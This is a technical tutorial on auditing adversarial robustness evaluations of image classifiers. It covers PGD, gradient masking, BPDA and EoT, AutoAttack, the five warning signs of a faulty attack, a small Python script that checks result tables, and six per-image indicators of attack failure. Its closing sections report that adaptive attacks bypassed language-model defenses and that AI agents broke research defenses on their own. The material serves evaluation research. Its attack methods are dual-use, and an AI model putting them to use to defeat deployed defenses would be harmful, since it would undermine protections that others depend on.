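# Automated checks on adversarial robustness evaluations: failure indicators, sanity tests and planted adversarial examples

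## Why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defenses against such inputs. They usually evaluate a defense by running a program that searches for adversarial examples and counting how often the search fails. A search can fail because no adversarial example exists within the limit, or because the attack was too weak or wrongly set up to find one. The reported results look the same in both cases, and Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues note in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) that most published defenses later fell to stronger attacks. Automated checks on robustness evaluations are meant to tell the two cases apart by testing the attack rather than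 the defense.

### What an attack does

A model assigns an image x to a class c(x), and the correct class is y. An adversarial example is a changed image x + δ with c(x + δ) ≠ y, where the size of the change δ is at most ε, the perturbation bound. The images within ε of x form the ε-ball around x. Most work on images measures size by the largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, ε is commonly 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

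Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett et al., 2025) defines robust accuracy as the share that the model classifies correctly at every point of the ε-ball, including the clean image. Checking every point is computationally infeasible for most networks, so papers use the same name for the share still classified correctly after a particular attack.

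Attacks differ in the access they need. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how fast and in which direction each output changes as the input changes. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, which may include a score for every class or just the final answer.

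Most classifiers produce raw class scores, the logits z(1), …, z(K). The softmax function turns these into probabilities, p(i) = exp z(i) / Σⱼ exp z(j), and the cross-entropy loss is L = −log p(y), where y is the correct class. The loss is near zero when p(y) is near one and grows as p(y) falls, so an attacker tries to increase the loss.

The usual tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. (It climbs the loss; the "descent" is on the loss with its sign flipped.) PGD starts at the clean image or at a random point of the ε-ball and repeats one update:

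xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Proj moves any pixel outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. Take three pixels with clean values 120, 60 and 3, a bound of 8 and a step of 2. Earlier steps have moved them to 127, 58 and 0. Suppose the gradient is now 0.4, −0.001 and −0.2. The step uses only the signs, so the pixels move to 129, 56 and −2. The first is now 9 away from its clean value, so Proj reduces it to 128. The second is within the allowed range and stays at 56. The third is below the minimum brightness, so Proj raises it to 0. The next step starts from 128, 56 and 0, where the gradient is computed again.

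### Why the reported number is an upper bound

Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and 60 of them have an adversarial example within the bound. The true robust accuracy on these images is 40%. If an attack finds adversarial examples for only 30 of the 60, the paper reports 70%. A stronger attack can lower that figure toward 40%, but no valid attack can lower it further. Readers can't tell from the reported 70% how far it is above the true value.

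Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They allowed that isolated points of higher loss might exist. The conjecture held up reasonably well for their own CIFAR-10 model, which they had trained on adversarial examples generated by PGD (adversarial training). Croce and Hein later attacked that model with a stronger suite in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), and its robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

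For small networks, exact robust accuracy can sometimes be computed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) rewrote the search for adversarial examples as an optimization problem. For each image, a solver can either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. The paper compared the results with PGD's on networks that classify handwritten digits. At ε = 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of images, and the exact figure was 4.38%. On a network with the same architecture, trained for and tested at ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% of images, and the exact figure was 48.98%. An evaluation with PGD would have reported a robust accuracy of 60.78% instead of 51.02%, even though PGD is a competent attack and the network was ordinary. PGD was most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial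 example lay close to the edge of the ε-ball.

More iterations do not reliably close such a gap. Doldo and colleagues show that PGD with a fixed step size often ends up cycling between the same few points on the boundary of the ball, after which more iterations are wasted.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can cause gaps much larger than ten points. It makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker, even though adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls masking that results from a defense's design "obfuscated gradients" and sorts it by cause into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

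Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some part of the model has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The row changes in jumps, so an attack has no slope to follow. The encoding's inventors built an attack for it, which reduced accuracy to 50% at ε = 0.031 on a model that used the encoding without adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the same kind of model to 0%.

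They used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forward, including any jumps, and replaces the non-differentiable part with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the approximation replaces each jump with a ramp. For a filter g whose output looks much like its input, such as JPEG compression, the approximation can be the identity function, so the gradient of f(g(x)) is approximated by the gradient of f at g(x). The approximate gradient makes each step slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps. Using the approximation on the forward pass as well makes the attack far weaker or useless.

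Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices at test time. Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen units in every layer, so the gradient under one random draw is a poor estimate of the gradient under the next. Expectation over transformation (EoT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over several independent draws before each attack step. The original evaluation of this defense used a single gradient step, whereas EoT with ten draws per step reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

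Gradients vanish or explode when a defense feeds its output back through a network many times, because the computation then behaves like an extremely deep network. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image toward more likely images before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack through the whole pipeline as impractical and reported 46% accuracy, but the BPDA attack reduced that to 9%. An attacker can also use reparameterization, which avoids differentiating through the purifying step by searching only among images that the step would leave unchanged.

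Masking can also arise in a model with no unusual components. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, with weight p(y) − 1 on the correct class and p(i) on each other class i. If the logits are 10, 8 and 5, and the first class is correct, p(y) is about 0.88 and the weights are nonzero. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, but in single-precision arithmetic p(y) then rounds to 1 and the other probabilities round to 0. The gradient and its sign are therefore zero, and PGD does not move from its starting point. Croce and Hein found something close to this in a published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% under their cross-entropy attack and 40.22% under their full suite of attacks.

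These remedies have limits against diffusion purifiers, a currently popular family of defenses that add noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to denoise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA with the identity does poorly here because diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably, whereas blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients through the whole purification, recomputing intermediate steps to save memory, and combined them with EoT. The original evaluation of the purifier DiffPure used approximate gradients and found a robust accuracy of 70.64%. Du and colleagues measured 45.69% with one purification run per image, and 42.75%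 with fifty. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, also report inflated robust accuracy for purifiers that run an optimization loop on each image, when the attack does not carry gradients through that loop.

### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

Evaluators therefore ask for adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defenders have fixed every detail of the defense, by an attacker who has full knowledge of it and is bound only by the stated limits on access and perturbation. Their case study covered nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks circumvented six of those completely and one partially.

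Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defense papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also used known techniques to circumvent thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which had come with such an evaluation. A common fault in these evaluations was reusing an attack that had been adapted to an earlier defense. Similar failures have since occurred with language-model defenses. Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve of them, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

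AutoAttack, the suite that Croce and Hein introduced, takes a different route. It removes the evaluator's chance to tune an attack badly by fixing all the settings in advance. It runs four attacks:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search toward each of nine wrong classes. Its loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides one gap between logits by another, so multiplying all logits by a constant changes nothing.
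- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses into a given wrong class, again for nine classes.
- Square is a black-box attack. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Using different attacks helps on a model like k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and so scrambles its gradients. FAB did not lower that model's clean accuracy of 79.28%, but Square lowered it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%. The original paper reported 52.4% under attack. Across 49 models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. AutoAttack remains in wide use, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*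 (2026) calls it a popular benchmark. However, its attacks are not adapted to each defense, and Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test for new defenses.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents attack defenses on their own. The strongest combination broke 37% of real research defenses and 87% of simpler, exercise-like ones, and models have improved much since then.

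### Passive checks, active tests and their errors

Some invented numbers illustrate how this history weakens the evidence from a failed attack. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed defenses work and all 10 survive the attacks in their own papers, but so do 45 of the 90 broken ones because the attacks on them are poor. All 55 papers then report impressive robust accuracy, and a reader who believes one of them is right 18% of the time. If checks on the attacks cut the share of broken defenses that survive from a half to one in twenty, the reader is right 69% of the time. Robustness comes in degrees, so the example is oversimplified, but it shows that a check is useful to the extent that it stops broken defenses from passing.

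Passive checks look for symptoms of failure in an attack's results or in the record of its run. Athalye and colleagues listed five such warning signs, including a success rate that does not rise when the perturbation bound grows. Active tests give the attack a task with a known solution and see whether it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues' binarization test does this by planting an adversarial example in a modified copy of the model. Passing an active test shows that the attack works on something close to the real target, while passing a passive check shows only that none of the listed symptoms appeared.

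Either kind of check can miss a flawed evaluation or raise a false alarm on a sound one. (Zimmermann and colleagues call a miss a "false positive".) In an active test, making the planted example harder to find reduces misses, because fewer poor attacks pass, but increases false alarms, because more good attacks fail. Zimmermann and colleagues regard the miss as the more dangerous error and advise starting with the hardest version of the test. Even a correct alarm does not show that the defense is broken, because the model may still be robust, and finding out requires a better attack.

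## Warning signs in the reported results

The passive checks that take the least work need only the table of results that a defense paper already reports. An attacker with more information, more steps or a larger perturbation bound can copy an attacker with less, so the stronger attacker should never do worse. If a table shows otherwise, at least one of the attacks missed adversarial examples that it could have found. The five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed all work this way, and each can be written as a violated inequality. A(attack, ε) denotes the accuracy that a model keeps under an attack with bound ε, so a lower A means a stronger attack.

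### The five signs

An iterative attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, so A(iterative, ε) ≤ A(one-step, ε). The usual one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. An iterative attack such as PGD could make the same move and then improve on it. The inequality can fail on a particular image, because PGD in practice takes small steps and can end at a lower loss than FGSM. But if FGSM reduces accuracy more than PGD across a whole test set, PGD is probably getting stuck at local peaks of the loss. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) suggest plotting the loss against the step number for a single image, and trying a smaller step size if the attack doesn't make mostly steady progress.

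A model's accuracy under a white-box attack should be no higher than under a black-box attack at the same ε, because a white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack. Gradient masking breaks this rule because it weakens only the attacks that use gradients. The original results for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed this sign. At ε = 0.031, the model kept 80% accuracy under the paper's own white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples on a different model and tries them on the target. Athalye and colleagues later reduced the accuracy to 30% with BPDA. RobustBench now automatically flags cases where a black-box attack does better than a white-box one.

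An attack with no effective bound should always succeed, so A(attack, ε) should reach 0 once ε covers the whole brightness range. Take brightness from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray picture. The model gives that picture a single answer, so its accuracy is at most 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other picture, including one that the model puts in a different class, so accuracy should be 0% unless the model gives every input the same answer. This check needs no second attack for comparison because the correct result is known in advance. If an attack falls short, its gradients are useless, it takes too few steps, or its steps are too short to cross the ball. Researchers have since automated the check as one of six indicators computed from an attack's own run. Passing the check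 is weaker evidence than failing it, because masking may affect only the neighborhood of each image, and an attack with a huge bound can leave that neighborhood.

If a gradient attack fails on an image, random sampling should fail on it too, so A(gradient, ε) ≤ A(random, ε). Adversarial examples usually fill a tiny part of the ε-ball, which makes random sampling a very inefficient way to find them. If it succeeds where PGD fails, the gradients are leading PGD away from adversarial examples that are common. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more random points per image. If one point in ten million is adversarial, 100,000 samples will find none 99% of the time, so finding none rules out only the most severe failures of the gradient attack.

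A model's accuracy under attack should not rise when the perturbation bound grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. In symbols, A(attack, ε₂) ≤ A(attack, ε₁) whenever ε₂ > ε₁. Athalye and colleagues also expect a much larger bound to bring a much higher attack success rate, so a flat curve is a warning sign too, unless accuracy has already reached zero. Gradient masking can flatten the curve, and so can a configuration error. For example, ten steps of 1/255 cannot move a pixel by more than 10/255, however large the bound.

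### Three signs in one study

The results in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) show three of these signs in models that had no defense. The networks classified bubbles on scanned ballots as filled or blank, and were attacked on 1,000 images, half of them filled. PGD and two other iterative attacks left one ResNet-20, trained only on clear marks, at 100% accuracy for every bound from 4/255 to 255/255. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 50% at 64/255 and to 0% at 255/255. So a one-step attack beat the iterative ones, the iterative attacks failed completely even when unbounded, and enlarging the bound did not help them. Under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, the accuracy of a second ResNet-20, trained on ambiguous marks as well, rose with the bound, from 16.8% at 4/255 to 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255.

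The cause was the rounding problem that large gaps between logits create. On one image the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, and the computed gradient was exactly zero. It is unclear why FGSM was unaffected, since it relies on the same gradient. Mahmood and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss with the difference between the two logits. APGD then reduced accuracy to 0% at 255/255 on both networks, and accuracy no longer rose as the bound increased on any of the six models they tested.

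The original figures were very wrong for the network trained on ambiguous marks, since the repaired attack reduced its accuracy to 0% even at 4/255. The network trained on clear marks kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 and 99.5% at 16/255 under the repaired attack, so the faulty attack had given nearly the right answer at small bounds by luck. A warning sign at 255/255 proves that the attack is faulty, but measuring the error at the bound people care about requires a better attack.

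The same results show why an unbounded attack should reduce accuracy to 0%, not just to chance level. A small convolutional network in the study kept 50% accuracy at 255/255 under the cross-entropy attack. With two classes, 50% is chance level, so a check against chance would have missed the problem. The repaired attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues included the five signs in a much longer list, sorted into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases. They included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations whose flaws it would have exposed. Some items concern documentation, such as releasing code and stating what the attacker knows. Others are further checks that a reader can make on the reported numbers.

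One warning sign is an attack that has not converged. If doubling the number of steps noticeably lowers accuracy, the attack stopped too early and the reported accuracy is too high. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that took a million. As the number of steps increases, accuracy should fall and then level off. A curve that is still falling at its last point shows that the attack was unfinished, though authors sometimes present a falling curve as good news by itself. A level curve isn't conclusive either, since PGD may only be cycling.

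The checklist also includes a curve of accuracy against the bound, extended to bounds large enough that accuracy reaches zero. This curve covers both the unbounded check and the larger-bound check. Most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognizable when noise changes pixels by up to 0.2, so a model that still appears accurate at that bound is suspect, even though the gray-image argument doesn't apply until 0.5.

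Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks on each image separately, because averages can hide an attack's failures. For example, a gradient attack and a black-box attack might each succeed on a different half of the test set. Their average success rates would match, even though the gradient attack failed on many images where the black-box attack succeeded. For the same reason, the final accuracy figure should combine the attacks image by image, as AutoAttack's does. Papers that report accuracy under only their single best attack overstate robustness.

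For defenses that make random choices, the checklist recommends fixing the randomness to one value and attacking again. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defenses to satisfy every item, and they point out that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defenses of the time, did not satisfy them all.

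### Checking a table by script

The following results are invented. They describe a ten-class model tested on 1,000 images, with a PGD step size of 2/255.

| Attack | Bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.0% |
| One-step | 8/255 | 70.5% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 8/255 | 62.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 61.8% |
| Square (black-box) | 8/255 | 54.0% |
| Random sampling | 8/255 | 88.5% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 16/255 | 47.0% |
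| PGD, 100 steps | 255/255 | 21.0% |

A hurried reader might find this reassuring. PGD beats the one-step attack, more steps barely matter, and accuracy falls as the bound grows. A script only has to compare pairs of numbers, with a small tolerance for noise:

```python
tolerance = 0.5
rules = [  # (warning, accuracy, highest value it should have)
    ("one-step beats iterative",      61.8, 70.5),
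    ("black-box beats white-box",     61.8, 54.0),
    ("random sampling beats PGD",     61.8, 88.5),
    ("larger bound does not help",    47.0, 61.8),
    ("unbounded attack falls short",  21.0,  0.0),
    ("attack has not converged",      62.0, 61.8),
]
for warning, accuracy, limit in rules:
    if accuracy > limit + tolerance:
        print(warning, round(accuracy - limit, 1))
```

It prints "black-box beats white-box 7.8" and "unbounded attack falls short 21.0". Part of the second failure may come from a badly chosen step size, since a hundred steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 200/255, which is too little to reach every possible image. But PGD could still have turned every image solid gray, which needs a change of at most 128/255 per pixel, and that should have cut accuracy to about 10%. The gradients are probably misleading the attack as well, and the result for Square also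 suggests this.

Per-image records would make the first warning more informative. Suppose Square succeeds on 110 images where PGD with 100 steps fails, and PGD succeeds on 32 where Square fails. The difference of 78 images accounts for the 7.8 points in the printout. Only 508 images survive both attacks, so the attacks already run put an upper bound of 50.8% on robust accuracy, lower than any figure in the table's rows at 8/255. The 110 images are also the place to start debugging, since each has an adversarial example that PGD should have found.

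A script like this can only compare results that the paper reports. Many papers leave out the unbounded attack or the random sampling, and a sensible script would mark those checks as "not tested" rather than "passed".

### When no sign appears

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case of masking, but other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defense could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and gives a counterexample from one of them.

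Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) is the counterexample. This defense adds new random noise to a network's weights or activations each time the network runs. Each value v becomes v + α·η, where η is Gaussian noise with the same spread as the values in that layer, and the network learns the scale α during adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues compared networks with and without PNI under ten-step PGD, then attacked the PNI networks again with EoT. They used 25 noise draws for ResNet50, tested on 100 ImageNet classes, and 5 for DeiT-S, an image transformer tested on all 1,000. The accuracies reported here are for noise on the weights with one scale per layer.

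| Network and bound | No PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

In every row, the network with PNI is less robust than the plain one when the attacker averages over the noise, although PNI appears to help when the attacker doesn't. For ResNet50 at 2/255, averaging turns an apparent gain of 4.8 points into a loss of 2.7.

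Such a defense could avoid all five signs because the noise makes each gradient less accurate without making it useless. PGD therefore still improves on a single step, a larger bound still helps, and an unbounded attack can still succeed. Black-box attacks might have exposed the problem, but the noise disrupts them too, and Carlini and colleagues name randomized models as the most common reason that gradient-free attacks fail. The inequalities compare attacks with one another, so noise that weakens all the attacks can leave their order unchanged. Popovic and colleagues rely on the original PNI paper for the finding that PNI shows none of the signs, and their own table confirms only that PGD beats the one-step attack. However, they measured the collapse under EoT themselves, and it is consistent across two quite different architectures.

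Recent papers still treat the absence of warning signs as evidence of robustness. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that black-box and other gradient-free attacks did no better than gradient-based ones, and takes this as an indication of genuine robustness rather than masking. That inference depends on how strong the black-box attacks were. Square used 2,847 queries on average and HopSkipJump used 1,923, whereas Carlini and colleagues consider more than 100,000 queries unremarkable for attacks on images. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, makes a similar argument from transfer attacks, which had almost no effect while white-box attacks had a large one. This is evidence against the crudest kind of masking, but transfer attacks also fail when the model they start from differs too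 much from the target, and the study leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

A recent example is A3, a defense that rescales a network's internal activations using a learned mask. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) check three properties to show that A3 does not depend on obfuscated gradients: attacks get stronger with more steps, attacks get stronger with a larger bound, and white-box attacks beat black-box ones. All three hold. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 62.43% under FGSM to 58.66% under PGD with 20 steps and 57.01% with 100. Accuracy also falls as the bound grows to 64/255, and Square, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, is weaker than the three white-box attacks. These results rule out a complete failure of the gradients, like the one in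 the ballot classifiers, but not a partial one, and 64/255 is only half the distance at which the gray-image argument applies.

The paper's other results suggest that a partial failure is likely. Adding A3 to the network raises accuracy by 9.5 points under 100-step PGD but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues also tested the trained network with the module off. Switching it on adds 8.1 points under PGD and 0.6 under AutoAttack, so at test time the module mostly makes PGD less effective. The training may well have produced a modest real gain, since even with the module off the network keeps 46.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 44.28% for the ordinary network. A3's mask also includes random noise, and the paper reports no attack that averages over it. If the noise stays on at test time, the natural next attack is EoT, which does average over it. Popovic and colleagues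 recommend adding an EoT check to the five signs for this kind of defense, but warn that masking could get past that check as well.

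## Six indicators computed from the attack's own run

A results table gives one accuracy figure per attack, but the attack's run also produces a gradient, a loss and a new point at every step on every image. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six yes-or-no indicators, I1 to I6, that an evaluator computes from this data for each image. Each indicator corresponds to one kind of fault and comes with a suggested repair.

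### The steps of a generic attack

Gradient attacks differ in detail, but most follow the same outline:

1. Choose a starting point, such as the clean image or a randomly changed copy of it.
2. Choose the model on which to compute gradients. This is usually the target itself. If the target is not differentiable, the attacker may use a surrogate, a similar model that is.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss and take a step.
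4. Project the result back into the ε-ball and the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times, then return the best point visited.

Pintor and colleagues write the attack as a minimization, so a lower loss is better for the attacker. One such loss subtracts the logit of the attacker's target, a wrong class, from the highest logit among the other classes. If the target's logit is 5 and the highest other logit is 7, the loss is 2. Once the loss falls below zero, the model picks the target class.

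| Indicator | Part of the attack at fault | Fires when | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1, unavailable gradients | Gradient | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| I2, unstable predictions | Gradient | The loss varies widely between nearly identical images | EoT |
| I3, silent success | Returned point | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a different point | Return the best point |
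| I4, incomplete optimization | Number or size of steps | The loss is still falling at the end | More steps or larger ones |
| I5, transfer failure | Choice of model | The result fools the surrogate but not the target | Better surrogate or loss |
| I6, unconstrained attack failure | Loss | The attack fails even with no bound | Different loss |

### Unusable gradients: I1 and I2

I1 fires on an image when the gradient there is exactly zero, or when the code that computes it stops with an error. Non-differentiable components and the rounding of very confident probabilities can both cause this. The listed repair is BPDA with the identity function, but computing the loss from the logits is a simpler fix for the rounding problem. I1 misses gradients that are tiny but not zero, and gradients of normal size that point the wrong way.

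I2 covers gradients that exist but are uninformative because the loss fluctuates from one point to the next. It compares the loss at the image, L₀, with the losses L₁, …, Lₛ at s random points very close to it:

V(x) = min( (1/s) · Σᵢ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀| , 1 )

V is the average relative change in the loss, capped at 1. Pintor and colleagues use 100 neighbors within a distance of 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. I2 fires when V is at least 10%. Suppose the loss at the image were 2.0 and there were only four neighbors, with losses of 1.5, 2.4, 2.1 and 1.8. The relative changes would be 25%, 20%, 5% and 10%, which average 15%, so I2 would fire.

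If a defense is randomized, each evaluation of the loss uses a new random draw, so V rises even though the neighbors are nearly identical images. I2 might therefore have flagged Parametric Noise Injection, the defense that showed none of the five warning signs, if its noise changes the loss by a tenth on average. Pintor and colleagues cite that case but did not test the defense.

To set the 10% threshold, they computed V on ten images for each of nine models. The two models with noisy losses averaged 0.41 and 1.00, and none of the other seven averaged more than 0.03. Any threshold between 10% and 30% would have given the same verdicts. They chose 10% because they consider a missed flaw much worse than a false alarm.

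Dividing by L₀ is a weakness because a loss near zero makes V large even when the loss barely varies. At a loss of 0.001, an average difference of 0.0002 gives a V of 20%. The published pseudocode also differs from the formula. It changes every pixel value independently by up to 0.0005, which moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 0.016, sixteen times the stated radius. Anyone who writes the test from the formula alone should recalibrate the threshold.

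### Faults in the search: I3, I4 and I5

PGD with a fixed step size can find an adversarial example and then move away from it. Suppose the loss is −0.2 at step 7, where the model is fooled, and 0.1 at step 10, where the run ends. If the attack returns the last point, it is recorded as a failure and the evaluator counts the image as robust. I3 flags exactly this case. A small wrapper around the attack can fix the problem automatically by keeping the best point found.

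I4 asks whether the attack stopped too early. The raw loss goes up and down, so the indicator uses the lowest loss reached so far, written L̂, which can only fall or stay level. It measures how much of the total improvement came in the last k of n steps:

D(x) = |L̂⁽ⁿ⁾ − L̂⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾| / (max L̂ − min L̂)

Pintor and colleagues set k to 10, and I4 fires when D is at least 1%. For example, a 20-step run starts with a loss of 2.0, and its best loss so far is 0.8 at step 10 and 0.5 at step 20. The last ten steps improved the best loss by 0.3 and the whole run improved it by 1.5, so D = 0.3 / 1.5 = 20% and I4 fires. With the same total improvement, the run would pass only if the last ten steps contributed less than 0.015.

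An earlier version of the work measured the bend in the loss curve instead. Pintor and colleagues assigned 90° to a curve that drops and then levels off, as it should, and 180° to one that was still falling. D is easier to compute, but its meaning depends on the length of the run. In a ten-step run, the last ten steps are the whole run, so D is 1 whenever the attack makes any progress. If the loss falls at a constant rate over n steps, D is 10/n, so a run of more than 1,000 steps would pass even though the loss never leveled off.

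D also doesn't distinguish an attack that has finished from one that is stuck. On defensive distillation, a defense whose gradients vanish, D averaged zero because the attack never moved. An attack that cycles between the same few points passes I4 too. Doldo and colleagues stop PGD as soon as it begins to cycle in this way, and get exactly the same robustness estimate in less time.

The 1% threshold came from the same nine models. The three attacks known not to converge had average D values of 100%, 17% and 7%. For the undefended network, whose evaluation was sound, the average was 0.28% with a standard deviation of 0.78%. Ten values below 1% with that average could not vary that much, so at least one of the network's ten images must have exceeded the threshold. Yet the main results show no I4 flag for that network. The threshold is evidently strict enough to flag a few images even in a good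 evaluation.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also shows the value of looking at single images by recording the step at which 20-step PGD first fooled each model on each image. Two adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves, but on the less robust network images failed at steps scattered throughout the run, while on the other many survived the whole attack. An evaluator could use such a record alongside I4. If images are still failing in the last few steps, a longer attack would probably break more of them.

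I5 applies when the attacker computes adversarial examples on a surrogate, and it fires if they fool the surrogate but not the target. The developers of one defense based on JPEG compression, for example, attacked their network with the compression removed, then tested the resulting images on the full system. Pintor and colleagues offer I5 as a way to measure whether an attack is adaptive, which evaluators otherwise have to judge themselves. I5 measures this only partly, because it does not fire if the attack also fails on the surrogate or if the attacker runs an unsuitable standard attack directly on the target.

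### The unbounded attack: I6

I6 automates a sanity test: an attack with no effective bound should always succeed. The evaluator reruns the attack without a bound, and I6 flags any image on which the attack still fails. The pseudocode drops the whole projection step, including the limits on brightness, so the attack can even use pixel values that no real image could have. If the attack still fails, the loss is probably leading it into a flat region or a local minimum that contains no adversarial example.

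The other possible cause is that the steps are too few or too short. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity, a defense that combines several networks, used ten steps of 0.003. Together they can move a pixel by at most 0.03, and the bound was 0.031, so removing the bound changes nothing for an attack that starts at the clean image. If the unbounded run kept those settings, as the pseudocode suggests, its failure on three images out of ten came from the settings and is little evidence about the loss.

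### The order of the checks

The order matters because some faults make other indicators meaningless. D, for instance, cannot be trusted when the loss is mostly noise. Pintor and colleagues recommend this sequence:

1. Choose the attack, its settings, the model and the test images.
2. Compute I1 and I2 on a small random subset, ten images in their experiments. If either fires on even one image, repair the gradients with BPDA or EoT before going further.
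3. Run the attack on all the images.
4. Check I3, I4 and I5. Apply the matching repairs and repeat the attack on the affected images.
5. If nothing fires and the attack still fails, compute I6 on a small subset. Again, one failure is enough to report a fault.

The procedure is only partly automatic. A program can return the best point or double the number of steps, but the repairs for I5 and I6 require someone to design a new loss or a better surrogate.

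The checks are very sensitive because a single failing image is enough to trigger them. If an unbounded attack would fail on 5% of all images, a random sample of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one failure. If it would fail on 20%, the chance is 89%.

### Seven flawed evaluations

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on nine image classifiers, using 100 images per classifier for most indicators and ten for I1, I2 and I6. Two of the evaluations were sound, and the main results show no flags for either. In these two, PGD with 100 steps reduced an undefended network to 0% accuracy and an adversarially trained one to 48%. The other seven repeated flawed evaluations from the papers that had introduced the defenses.

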